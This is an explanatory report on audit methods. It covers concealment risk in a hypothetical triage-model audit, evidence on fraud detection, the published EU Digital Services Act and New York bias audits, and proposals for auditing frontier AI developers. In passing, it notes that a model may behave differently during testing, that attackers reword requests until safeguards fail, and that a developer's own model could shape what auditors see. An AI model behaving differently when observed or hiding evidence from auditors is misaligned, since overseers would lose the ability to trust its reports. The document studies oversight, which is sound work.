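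Honest errors can also hide fraud. In a model by Matsumura and Tucker, which Cook reviews, an initial test of transactions was more useful when internal controls were good, because fraud stood out more among fewer random errors. The triage vendor's duplicate patient numbers and late hospital records could make a falsified entry look like another mistake. Fixing those routine problems would make fraud easier to detect, even if they had little effect on the miss rate.

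### Concealment in the triage audit

The triage auditor can allow for concealment in its sampling plan in the same way as for an honest fault in the records or test setting. Let *q* be the chance that the vendor's records hide an existing material misstatement from every test. Let *b* be the chance that the sample contains no misses even though the records would reveal them. Then

*detection risk = q + (1 − q)b*

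If *q* is 0.10, keeping detection risk at 0.125 requires *b* to be at most 0.025 / 0.9, or about 0.028, so the auditor needs 178 urgent cases instead of 103. If *q* is 0.125 or more, no sample is large enough to keep detection risk at that level.

| *q* | Cases needed if the vendor's controls work (detection risk 0.125) | Cases needed if they do not (detection risk 0.0625) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103 | 138 |
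| 0.02 | 111 | 156 |
| 0.05 | 126 | 215 |
| 0.10 | 178 | No sample is large enough |
| 0.12 | 256 | No sample is large enough |
| 0.125 | No sample is large enough | No sample is large enough |

The last column probably applies if senior managers are doing the concealing, since they may also have overridden the label rechecks. The auditor then has to reach a lower detection risk with less reliable records.

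Suppose there is a 10% chance that a material misstatement is concealed from the auditor's tests (*q* = 0.10). An auditor who tested 103 cases without allowing for this would have a detection risk of about 0.21. With a risk of material misstatement of 0.4, audit risk would be 8.5% instead of 5%. If the auditor never raised a false alarm, about 12% of the claims they passed would be materially wrong, compared with 7.7% without concealment.

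Unintentional faults are easier to deal with than deliberate concealment. If the auditor finds that a test server fills in missing blood pressure readings, the auditor can correct the problem, and the server will not develop a new fault in response. When the auditee is concealing something, *q* can rise again after the auditee learns about a new check.

The value of *q* depends on what share of misstatements are deliberate and how often the concealment succeeds. If 20% of material misstatements are deliberate, and concealment hides half of those from every test, *q* is 0.10. The auditor cannot estimate either figure from its own clean results, because successful concealment also produces a clean result.

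### How often auditors uncover fraud

Some evidence on successful concealment comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales investigated who first brought frauds to light at large American companies. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 and kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed dismissed cases, very small settlements and other cases unlikely to involve fraud by the company's managers. For each of the 216 remaining cases, they searched about 800 news articles to find out who had started the chain of events that exposed the fraud.

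Auditors uncovered 10% of the fraud cases, compared with 17% for employees, 13% for the media, 13% for regulators outside the financial markets, and 7% for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. This is consistent with auditors looking harder when they have more to lose by missing fraud, although companies and investors were also more alert at the time.

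These percentages do not mean that auditors detect 10% of frauds, because the sample contains only frauds that came to light. It may also miss cases in which an auditor made a company correct its accounts before publication, since those may not lead to a lawsuit. The frauds are also alleged, not proven, since nearly all the cases were settled without an admission of wrongdoing.

Dyck and colleagues also found that auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than auditors who did not. The simple inspection game leaves out this cost. If detecting a misstatement cost the auditor an extra 10 in lost business, the misstatement rate in the illustrative game would rise from 5% to 10%.

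*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds go undetected. Andersen had audited Enron, and after the Enron scandal its other clients had to find new auditors and faced much closer scrutiny from investors and journalists. The study looked only at frauds that began before this scrutiny, so it could not have affected companies' decisions to commit them.

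The method assumes that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies. In a hypothetical case where fraud was then found at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies, normal scrutiny would have caught at most one-third of the frauds. The true share could be lower, because even the closer scrutiny of Andersen's former clients may have missed some frauds.

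The main estimate was about one-third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The estimate was 29% for frauds that auditors exposed, either directly or by qualifying their opinions. Other measures gave higher figures, up to 52% for SEC enforcement actions over accounting or auditing. Dyck and colleagues assume that Andersen's clients were typical, which may seem doubtful after Enron. They cite earlier comparisons that found no difference between Andersen's audits and those of other firms.

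An auditor cannot use these estimates to set *q* for the triage audit, because they concern securities fraud at large companies and many of the frauds did not involve the accounts. But they make it hard to assume that concealment usually fails. If the triage vendor's records hid 70% of deliberate misstatements from every test, *q* would reach 0.125 once about 18% of materially wrong claims were deliberate.

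*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), has newer data on fraud by people against their own employers. It covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Of these, 43% were detected through tips, 15% by internal audit, 13% by management review, and only about 2% by external audit. The 2% figure is weak evidence about audits of a published claim, because 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, often in amounts that an external auditor would not consider material, and only 6% involved false financial statements. The figures on concealment are more relevant to the triage vendor. Only 11% of the frauds involved no attempt at concealment, and 28% involved creating fraudulent electronic documents or files.

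### Evidence that is harder to falsify

An auditor can lower *q* by using evidence that the auditee cannot change alone or without leaving a trace. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors of leading AI developers need secure access to non-public information, such as model internals, records of the company's computing use, and interviews with staff. They propose several levels of assurance, the highest of which would let auditors rule out material deception by the auditee, but they judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible. The methods below can therefore make concealment harder, but an auditor should not assume that any combination of them reduces *q* to zero.

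A simple improvement is to take evidence directly from the live system that hospitals use. With read-only access, the triage auditor could copy log entries as the model creates them instead of asking the vendor for a file at the end of the year. The vendor would have little time to alter anything. The vendor would have to pay for some engineering work and protect patients' privacy. The auditor would still need to check that the log included every ranking and that its read-only access covered every server.

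Another approach is to have the vendor create evidence of what its records contained before the auditor requests them. Every night, the vendor could calculate a cryptographic hash of the day's log and send it to an outside organisation, which would record the hash and the date. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one entry. At the end of the year, the auditor could recalculate the hashes from the log it received. If they matched the recorded hashes, the auditor could be confident that nobody had altered the log since those were recorded. This method is inexpensive, but it does not establish that the entries were true or complete when they were hashed.

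The vendor should freeze the log before the auditor selects a sample, so that nobody can correct only the entries the auditor will check. Suppose a manager had falsified 60 of 10,000 entries to hide misses. If the auditor compared 103 random entries with the hospitals' own copies of the rankings, the sample would have about a 46% chance of including at least one false entry. With 500 entries, the chance would be about 95%.

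The auditor can compare the vendor's log with hospital records only if the hospitals kept copies. Outside data can lower *q* substantially because the vendor does not control it. If the comparison revealed half of the concealed misstatements, *q* would fall from 0.10 to 0.05, and the auditor would need 126 cases instead of 178. At 15 minutes per case, that would save nurses 13 hours of labelling. The comparison itself takes time, and it is less useful if the hospitals import their records from the vendor. For a consumer chatbot, there may be no outside organisation with a complete record of its answers.

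The auditor also needs to know that the model it tested is the one hospitals use. If a hash of the tested model file matches a hash of the file on the production server, the files are almost certainly identical. But the auditor may have to take the vendor's word for which file the server runs.

A zero-knowledge proof can address this problem while keeping the model secret. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a value that ties the vendor to one model without revealing that model. It can then generate a proof that the committed model would produce a particular ranking from a particular patient's data. The auditor checks the proof against the data and the ranking that the hospital received.

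Producing such proofs generally takes much more computing power than running the model, especially for large models. A vendor could reduce the computation by proving only a random sample of rankings, as long as it fixed the inputs and outputs before learning which rankings the auditor would choose. Even a valid proof would not establish that the patient's data were correct, that a nurse saw the ranking or that the ranking was right.

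Secure hardware can provide similar evidence with less computation. Some processors can run software in a protected area designed to prevent even the machine's owner from changing that software. The processor then signs a statement identifying the software, and the auditor can check the signature using information from the manufacturer. If the statement also covers the model file, the auditor can check whether the file matches the model that was tested.

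This method requires trust in the manufacturer, and a design flaw or a physical attack could defeat the protection. The auditor also has to check that the vendor sends all its hospital traffic to the protected machines, for example by comparing the number of rankings those machines produced with the number hospitals received. Changes elsewhere in the system, such as a different alarm threshold in the software that displays the rankings, could still affect patients. Even if the tested and deployed models are identical, test results can be misleading because a model may behave differently during testing.

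Whistleblowers can reveal things that none of these records contain, such as an instruction to leave a failed test out of a report. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. They attribute the difference to an American law that gives people who report fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered, which matters more in healthcare because the government pays for much of it. In their sample, successful whistleblowers under that law received an average of $46.7 million.

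Of the employees who exposed fraud and were publicly named, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The study found no evidence that the legal protection introduced after Enron changed how often employees exposed fraud. Legal protection may therefore achieve little if employees do not believe it will work.

The triage auditor could give the vendor's staff and the hospitals a confidential way to contact it. ACFE reports that 55% of tips came from employees and 21% from customers, so the channel should be open to both. In its data, frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with formal reporting mechanisms and 17 months at those without. Organisations with these mechanisms may also have better controls generally, so the mechanisms may not explain the whole difference.

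In the inspection game, a more than 20% chance of an insider exposing a misstatement would deter the auditee even if every audit were light. Real companies seem harder to deter. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, even though about one-third of corporate frauds are discovered.

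## The record of audits required by EU and New York City law

Since 2023, Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act has required audits of very large online platforms and search engines, and New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of automated hiring tools. The published reports show how auditors work when audits are compulsory.

### How EU auditors reach an opinion

Under Article 8 of the European Commission's Regulation 2024/436, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions on each obligation, with reasonable assurance. "Positive" means that the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks on the platform's benchmarks or recommends improvements that do not affect the conclusion. "Negative" means that the platform did not comply. An auditor who cannot reach any of these conclusions must explain why.

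The auditor then gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any single conclusion is negative. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations, although many do not apply to every platform. If 75 obligations applied to a platform and it had an independent 6% chance of failing each one, it would avoid a negative opinion only about 1% of the time. A negative opinion is therefore weak evidence of how well a platform complied overall.

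Article 8 does not say how a missing conclusion affects the overall opinion, and auditors have left many conclusions out.

### Three rounds of platform audits

Nineteen services published audit reports in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the audits. FTI Consulting audited X and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 services received negative opinions, and Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* identifies Wikipedia as the exception.

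In the second round, 23 services published reports. Temu and XNXX, which also had to undergo an audit, had not published theirs by December 2025. KPMG (2026) compared the conclusions from the two rounds.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 18 | 19 |
| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive conclusions with comments | 17% | 15% |
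| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |

In the second round, KPMG counts one positive opinion (Stripchat) and one positive with comments (Snapchat), and treats Facebook and Instagram separately.

KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, describes the change between rounds as a steady improvement. But the three percentages add up to 100% in both years, so they seem to leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If an auditor gives a negative conclusion one year and none the next, the negative share falls even if the platform has changed nothing. The second round also included services that the first did not.

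Auditors may also disagree about what an obligation requires. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audits of eight platforms under Article 26(2), which concerns the disclosure of paid content such as influencer marketing. All eight passed, although the auditors understood the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour. Under ISAE 3000, this would be a problem with the reliability of the criteria.

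The vaguest obligations are in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights or public health. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed how all 19 first-round reports handled these articles. The auditors mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a measure to reduce it.

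A platform must assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a "critical impact" on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. In these recommendations, none of the three auditors said that a particular feature should have been assessed, which would have required deciding what counts as critical.

### X's recommender system in two audits

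Two audits have included X's recommender system. FTI carried out the first, and BDO carried out the second, which covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025.

Article 34(2) requires a platform to consider how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect systemic risks. According to Albert, FTI found basic gaps in X's analysis of all of these. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it. FTI also criticised X for treating its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves up more borderline content but limits its spread, only as a way of reducing risk. FTI expected X to consider whether leaving the content up also created risk.

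FTI gave negative conclusions on Articles 34(2) and 35(1), the only negative conclusions on systemic risks in the first round. As Albert describes them, FTI's objections were about analysis X had not done. They did not establish how X's recommender system treated borderline posts.

X declined to implement the recommendations. It cited the Commission's continuing investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO for the next audit.

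BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) states that the firm worked under ISAE 3000 and sought reasonable assurance. For its risk analysis, BDO used sources including X's website, transparency reports, internal audits and risk assessments. It then rated the inherent, control and detection risk for each obligation as low, medium or high.

BDO's ratings do not follow the audit risk formula, under which detection risk should fall as inherent and control risk rise. It rated inherent and control risk high and detection risk medium for Article 20(2), on users' complaints, but rated all three low for Article 20(5), also on complaints. BDO may have been rating how hard a misstatement would be to find instead of how much detection risk it could accept. It planned the same broad combination of procedures, "Controls and substantive", for both duties, so readers cannot tell from the table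 how the ratings affected the amount of testing.

Two articles regulate recommender systems directly. Article 27 requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of these systems, and Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer an option that is not based on profiling. In its general description of its tests, BDO lists asking knowledgeable people, observing processes and inspecting records as control tests, and describes substantive testing as checking the accuracy and completeness of transparency reports. The description does not mention experiments on a recommender system, although the Commission's recitals recommend tests in simulated environments.

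BDO gave no negative conclusions, so X passed on Articles 27 and 38, with or without comments. BDO also reported no changes to the audited systems during the ten months. That would be surprising for a recommender system, since the Commission's recitals use the disclosure duties for such systems as an example of auditing an algorithm that is regularly updated.

On Article 34(2), where FTI had found gaps in X's analysis of the recommender system, BDO gave no conclusion. Its report covers 75 obligations:

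| BDO's treatment | Obligations |
|---|---|
| Positive or positive with comments | 51 |
| Checked the design of X's processes only, because X reported no relevant events in the period | 14 |
| No conclusion, because the Commission was investigating | 10 |

A process could pass a check of its design without evidence that it worked. One of the 14 duties was Article 22(6), on organisations that submit too many inaccurate reports of illegal content. X's *2025 BDO Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists the conclusion on this duty as "positive with comments".

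BDO called its overall opinion "'Negative' (Qualified)" because of the ten missing conclusions, and wrote that it would otherwise have been positive with comments. The label is confusing because BDO had not given a negative conclusion on any obligation. BDO also wrote that it lacked sufficient evidence to form a conclusion on X's compliance, which is how an auditor would word a disclaimer under ISAE 3000. It would have been clearer to give no overall opinion and explain why, as Article 8(8) allows.

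FTI's overall opinion was also negative, so readers who see only the label could easily think that FTI and BDO reached the same result.

### Obligations under investigation

BDO followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors in many cases not to give a conclusion on an obligation while the Commission is investigating the platform's compliance with it. For this reason, auditors in the first round gave disclaimers on systemic risk duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

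The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. BDO added that it had too little documentation of the reasons for the proceedings against X, and of the criteria behind them, to identify all the risks or design adequate tests. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. He cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law allows such disclaimers.

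The auditors' argument is stronger for positive conclusions than for negative ones. Evidence they had not seen could easily overturn a finding that X had assessed its risks properly. It is much less likely to overturn a finding that X's risk assessment lacked a legally required analysis, because an auditor can see the omission in X's documents.

Uncertainty about the criteria is a problem, but it also affects platforms that the Commission is not investigating. In the first round of audits, auditors applied the same vague rules to those platforms and gave most of them positive conclusions on Articles 34 and 35, with or without comments.

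The Commission's regulation also seems to conflict with the practice. It requires auditors to test when there are outside signs of audit risk, and an investigation seems to be such a sign, although the regulation does not specifically mention investigations. Albert reports that the Commission had not formally addressed the practice by December 2025.

These disclaimers make it hard to check the auditors' findings against the Commission's decisions. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency obligations that it had been investigating since December 2023. BDO's report can't be compared with the fine because BDO had given no conclusion on any duty under investigation, including those on advertising archives and researchers' access to data. FTI had given negative conclusions on systemic risks, but the Commission was still investigating them. Even where an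 auditor and the Commission both reach a result, they may have examined different periods. BDO's audit period began eight months after the Commission opened its proceedings.

More specific guidance may help. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on protecting children online. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies now compare their child protection processes with these guidelines. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected this argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Some companies had not yet published their 2026 reports when Scott and Jahangir wrote on 1 December.

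### Finding New York's bias audits

New York City's law gives auditors a narrower task. The main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection or scoring rate divided by the rate of the highest group.

Employers post summaries of their audit results on their own websites. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, knew of no public collection of these audits, so a team of six spent hundreds of hours searching for them. They found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, for July 2023 to early November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, according to an industry report, though not all such software falls under the law.

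*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, had earlier found 13 different audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. These small numbers are hard to interpret. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has decided that it does not apply. The paper's title refers to this problem. Some employers may also have stopped using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had done so even though the city was not enforcing the law.

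The law requires a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors also posted the new report at the old report's web address, which erased the previous results.

The published results look better when counted by ratio than by audit. Across the 13 reports in *Null Compliance*, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, the threshold that US regulators use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These figures are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. An audit with 15 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, would have at least one below that threshold about 46% of the time.

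Both figures cover only published audits, not hiring tools in general. These audits may be unusually favourable, because an employer that expects an embarrassing result can stop using the tool or decide that the law does not cover it.

### Dependence on employers' and vendors' data

Bias auditors usually depend on employers and vendors for data about applicants. In a study of the New York law by Groves and colleagues (2024), summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, auditors described difficulty getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law was so open to interpretation that a dishonest company could choose favourable data or comply in a way that defeated the law's purpose.

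Under the law, historical data from actual use of the tool is preferred to test data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data, and could not identify the source for the remaining 9%. Some of the test data had little to do with hiring. In one audit, a program generated random scores for invented applicants. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. In both cases, an auditor could calculate the impact ratios correctly without learning anything about the tool's effect on real applicants.

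Historical data can also be misleading, because the law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose employers A and B use the same vendor's tool, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to each. A sets a high threshold and selects 200 men and 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.5. B sets a low threshold and selects 800 men and 800 women, for a ratio of 1. In the combined data, the selection rate is 45% for women and 50% for men, so the ratio is 0.9. Employer A can publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.5.

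Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. They found apparently identical results in reports from different employers. All the duplicates were in audits by DCI Consulting Group, and all but one concerned tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling data across employers could explain the duplicates, but the reports did not make clear whether this had happened.

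Missing data on applicants' race or sex was an even more common problem. Eighty-three percent of the audits reported that some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law lets auditors leave them out of the impact ratios if the report states how many there are.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants of unknown sex could change the results. Suppose a tool selected 76 of 200 women (38%) and 40% of men, so the women's impact ratio is 0.95. The auditor would report this ratio without counting another 100 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 100 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 76 out of 300, or 25%, and the ratio would be 0.63. If all 100 were women the tool selected, the rate would be 176 out of 300, or 59%, and the ratio would be 1.47.

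They applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if the missing applicants all belonged to one group, which they acknowledge is unlikely. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

Some auditors made claims that their data could not support. One firm said that tools had "passed" its standards even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed. Another report used only test data but marked every result green for "clear".

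### Enforcement in New York

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed companies.

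The department found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), state auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases that the department had missed. If all 17 were real, the department missed about 94% of the cases. However, 32 companies are too few to estimate compliance across the city.

Complaints were unlikely to make up for weak reviews. Applicants may not know that employers used an automated tool, and N'dure reports that the city's hotline misrouted 75% of the state auditors' test calls about such tools. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department promised to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

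### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under both laws, the company with an interest in the result can choose and pay its auditor, as is normal in financial audits. Lam and colleagues, who work for a firm that sells bias audits, consider an auditor independent if it has no contract with the auditee, or if rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest apply when the auditee pays. The two laws have different safeguards.

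| | EU platform audits | New York bias audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | The platform | Usually the employer or the tool's vendor |
| Other work | No related non-audit services for the platform in the 12 months before or after the audit | The auditor may not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool |
| Financial interests | Fees may not depend on the result | No employment relationship or material financial interest in the employer or vendor |
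| Length of the relationship | At most 10 consecutive years | No limit |
| Who receives the results | The Commission, the national regulator and the public | The public, through a summary on the employer's website |

The EU's ban on related services is fairly broad. The Commission's examples include developing a platform's internal controls, subcontracting its content moderation and testing its compliance for internal purposes. A firm may still audit the platform's accounts, which can bring in fees it would not want to lose. A firm that audits the same platform for a second year must also check whether the platform met its audit duties the year before, so Article 16 requires the firm to explain how it has kept its assessment objective.

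None of these safeguards prevents opinion shopping, in which a company looks for an auditor likely to give it the conclusion it wants. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three firms has an independent 80% chance of detecting a certain breach. If a platform picks one at random, detection risk is 20%. If the platform can find out which firms would miss the breach, it avoids detection unless all three would find it, and detection risk rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

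X could have predicted that BDO would withhold some conclusions, because BDO belonged to a group that had published guidance recommending this. Albert treats the switch from FTI to BDO as an example of an inconvenient auditor losing its client. The timing supports this reading, but X's motive is not known, and the law does not require a platform to keep the same auditor. X's overall opinion was still negative after the switch, but the second report no longer contained the negative conclusions on systemic risks or recommendations for correcting the problems FTI had found.

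Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second. FTI found Pornhub non-compliant two years in a row, so a negative conclusion does not always lead a platform to change auditors. Keeping the same auditor carries a risk, however, since the auditor may become reluctant to contradict its earlier conclusions.

Opinion shopping would be harder to notice in New York. An employer that dislikes its first audit can commission a second and publish only the more recent one. Employers do not have to file their audits with the city, so the department would not automatically learn of the first. Gerchick and colleagues found that almost all employers with reports for both years kept the same auditor.

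Outsiders also can't easily judge whether a contract gives the auditor enough freedom. The Commission's regulation requires the auditor to attach the contract to its report, but the published version of BDO's report marks the contract with X as confidential. BDO also states that, as far as the law allows, it accepts responsibility for its work only to X. The Commission is one of the report's intended users, but that clause might leave it with no claim against BDO if the report were wrong.

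Auditors also have complaints about the system. Lam and colleagues write that most rules offer little guidance on how to perform an audit, which makes quality inconsistent and exposes auditors to liability for false assurance. They also want auditors to have formal accreditation. Clearer criteria would weaken the European auditors' main reason for withholding conclusions, but would not stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor. Lam and colleagues list other safeguards, including having the government select the auditor. Auditors would then have less reason to worry about losing a client, although they would still depend on the auditee for most of their evidence.

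The European Commission has begun evaluating the Digital Services Act, which could lead to changes. According to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026), the Commission is collecting evidence until 22 January 2027 and aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027.

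## Audits of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose models. Illinois will require the largest of them to have annual audits from 2028, and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on outside audits in September 2026. Frontier developers' safety claims are harder to audit than a hiring tool's impact ratios, because the claims concern rare and severe harm and because the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

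Suppose a developer claims its safeguards let through at most one in 100,000 requests for help with a biological weapon. An auditor using the sampling formula from the triage example, with a detection risk of 5%, would have to try about 300,000 such requests without seeing a failure. If an expert needed five minutes to judge each answer, the work would take 25,000 hours. The result could still mislead, because attackers reword a request until some version works instead of choosing requests at random.

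An auditor of a weaker model could avoid this problem by checking that the model lacked the knowledge to help, however anyone phrased the question. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that this argument is no longer enough once models cross higher capability thresholds. The claim then depends on safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers, and these have measurable failure rates.

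In the triage example, the auditor could also compare the vendor's log with hospital records. But a frontier developer's training runs, unreleased models and failed internal tests may leave no records outside the company for an auditor to check.

### The scope of a frontier AI audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, is the fullest proposal for such audits. It would have auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Under ISAE 3000, verifying the claims would be an attestation engagement. Evaluating the practices requires suitable criteria, and industry best practice qualifies only if it is written down precisely enough for two auditors to apply it in the same way.

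The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the system; theft of models or user data; and harmful social effects, such as addiction to AI. It would examine the whole company, because good results from one part can lead to wrong conclusions about the rest. For example, an auditor who tested only a public chatbot would learn nothing about a more capable model that the developer was using internally.

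The auditor would need access to model internals, training processes, records of computing use, governance records and staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. Auditors should be careful with that method because, if the developer's own model wrote the summaries, the developer would again control what the auditor saw, and omissions would be hard to notice.

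An ISAE 3000 report on a process ordinarily applies only to the period examined. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to expire automatically when those conditions change. A finding about a model's safeguards might expire when the developer releases a new version, while a finding about how the board handles safety warnings could last longer. The auditor would combine occasional deep assessments with reviews after major events and automated monitoring of parts that change quickly.

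Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or insure against their failures, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. Its listed authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor examines and how much it must rely on the developer's honesty.

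| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information that the company supplies | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Some of the company's statements, but fewer | Recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
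| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions, though the auditor cannot rule out material deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Nothing that could conceal material deception | Not yet feasible |

AALs do not correspond to limited and reasonable assurance. Under ISAE 3000, the level of assurance depends on how much audit risk the auditor accepts, regardless of the claim being audited. A higher AAL changes the scope of the audit, the auditor's access and how much the auditor relies on the company together.

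An auditor could give reasonable assurance on a narrow claim at AAL-1. If a developer stated that the public version of its model refused at least 99% of a fixed list of 5,000 requests, the auditor could submit the requests itself and would need to trust the developer very little. An auditor at AAL-2 might examine the whole company but rely so heavily on interviews that it had enough evidence only for limited assurance.

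The effect of trust is easier to see with *q*, the chance that the auditee's records hide an existing material misstatement from every test. Detection risk cannot fall below *q*. Suppose the risk of material misstatement is 0.4 and the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%. If *q* is 0.2 at AAL-1, audit risk is at least 8%, however many tests the auditor runs. If the extra access at AAL-2 reduces *q* to 0.1, the minimum falls to 4% and the target is within reach. (These values are illustrative.)

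AAL-4 is meant to provide more than reasonable assurance, under which an auditor may still miss a fraud. To rule out material deception, *q* would have to be close to zero for the entire company. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and pilot audits to make the two highest levels feasible. That seems achievable for a claim about one model file, but it would be much harder to show that no executive had told a team to stop recording its test results.

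### Reviews of compliance with safety frameworks

Many developers have published safety frameworks, which are their own rules for keeping catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) count 12 companies that had such a framework by May 2025 and examine how an outsider could check whether a company follows its framework. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati technology company, had already promised to commission such reviews.

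A compliance review covers only whether a developer follows its framework, so a developer that promised very little could comply fully. Judging whether the framework is good enough requires an adequacy review.

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess compliance. The reviewer can apply the framework's text directly, turn it into a list of controls and check each one, or turn it into a list of processes and rate how mature each process is. Suppose a framework promises tests for dangerous biological knowledge before the release of every "major new model". Last year the company released eight models, called five of them major and tested those five. A reviewer who used the text as it stands might find full compliance. To write a control, the reviewer would first have to define "major", perhaps by the amount of computing power used in training, and might then find that two of the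 other three models should have had the tests. (The example is invented.)

The paper combines its options into three packages.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and domain experts |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts and similar material | Internal reports, system documentation and staff interviews as well | Also operational evidence, and technical evidence such as code and monitoring systems |
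| Method | The framework's own text | A light set of controls | A comprehensive set of controls |
| Public disclosure | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect of non-compliance | No delay to any work | Delay to certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay to certain actions until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

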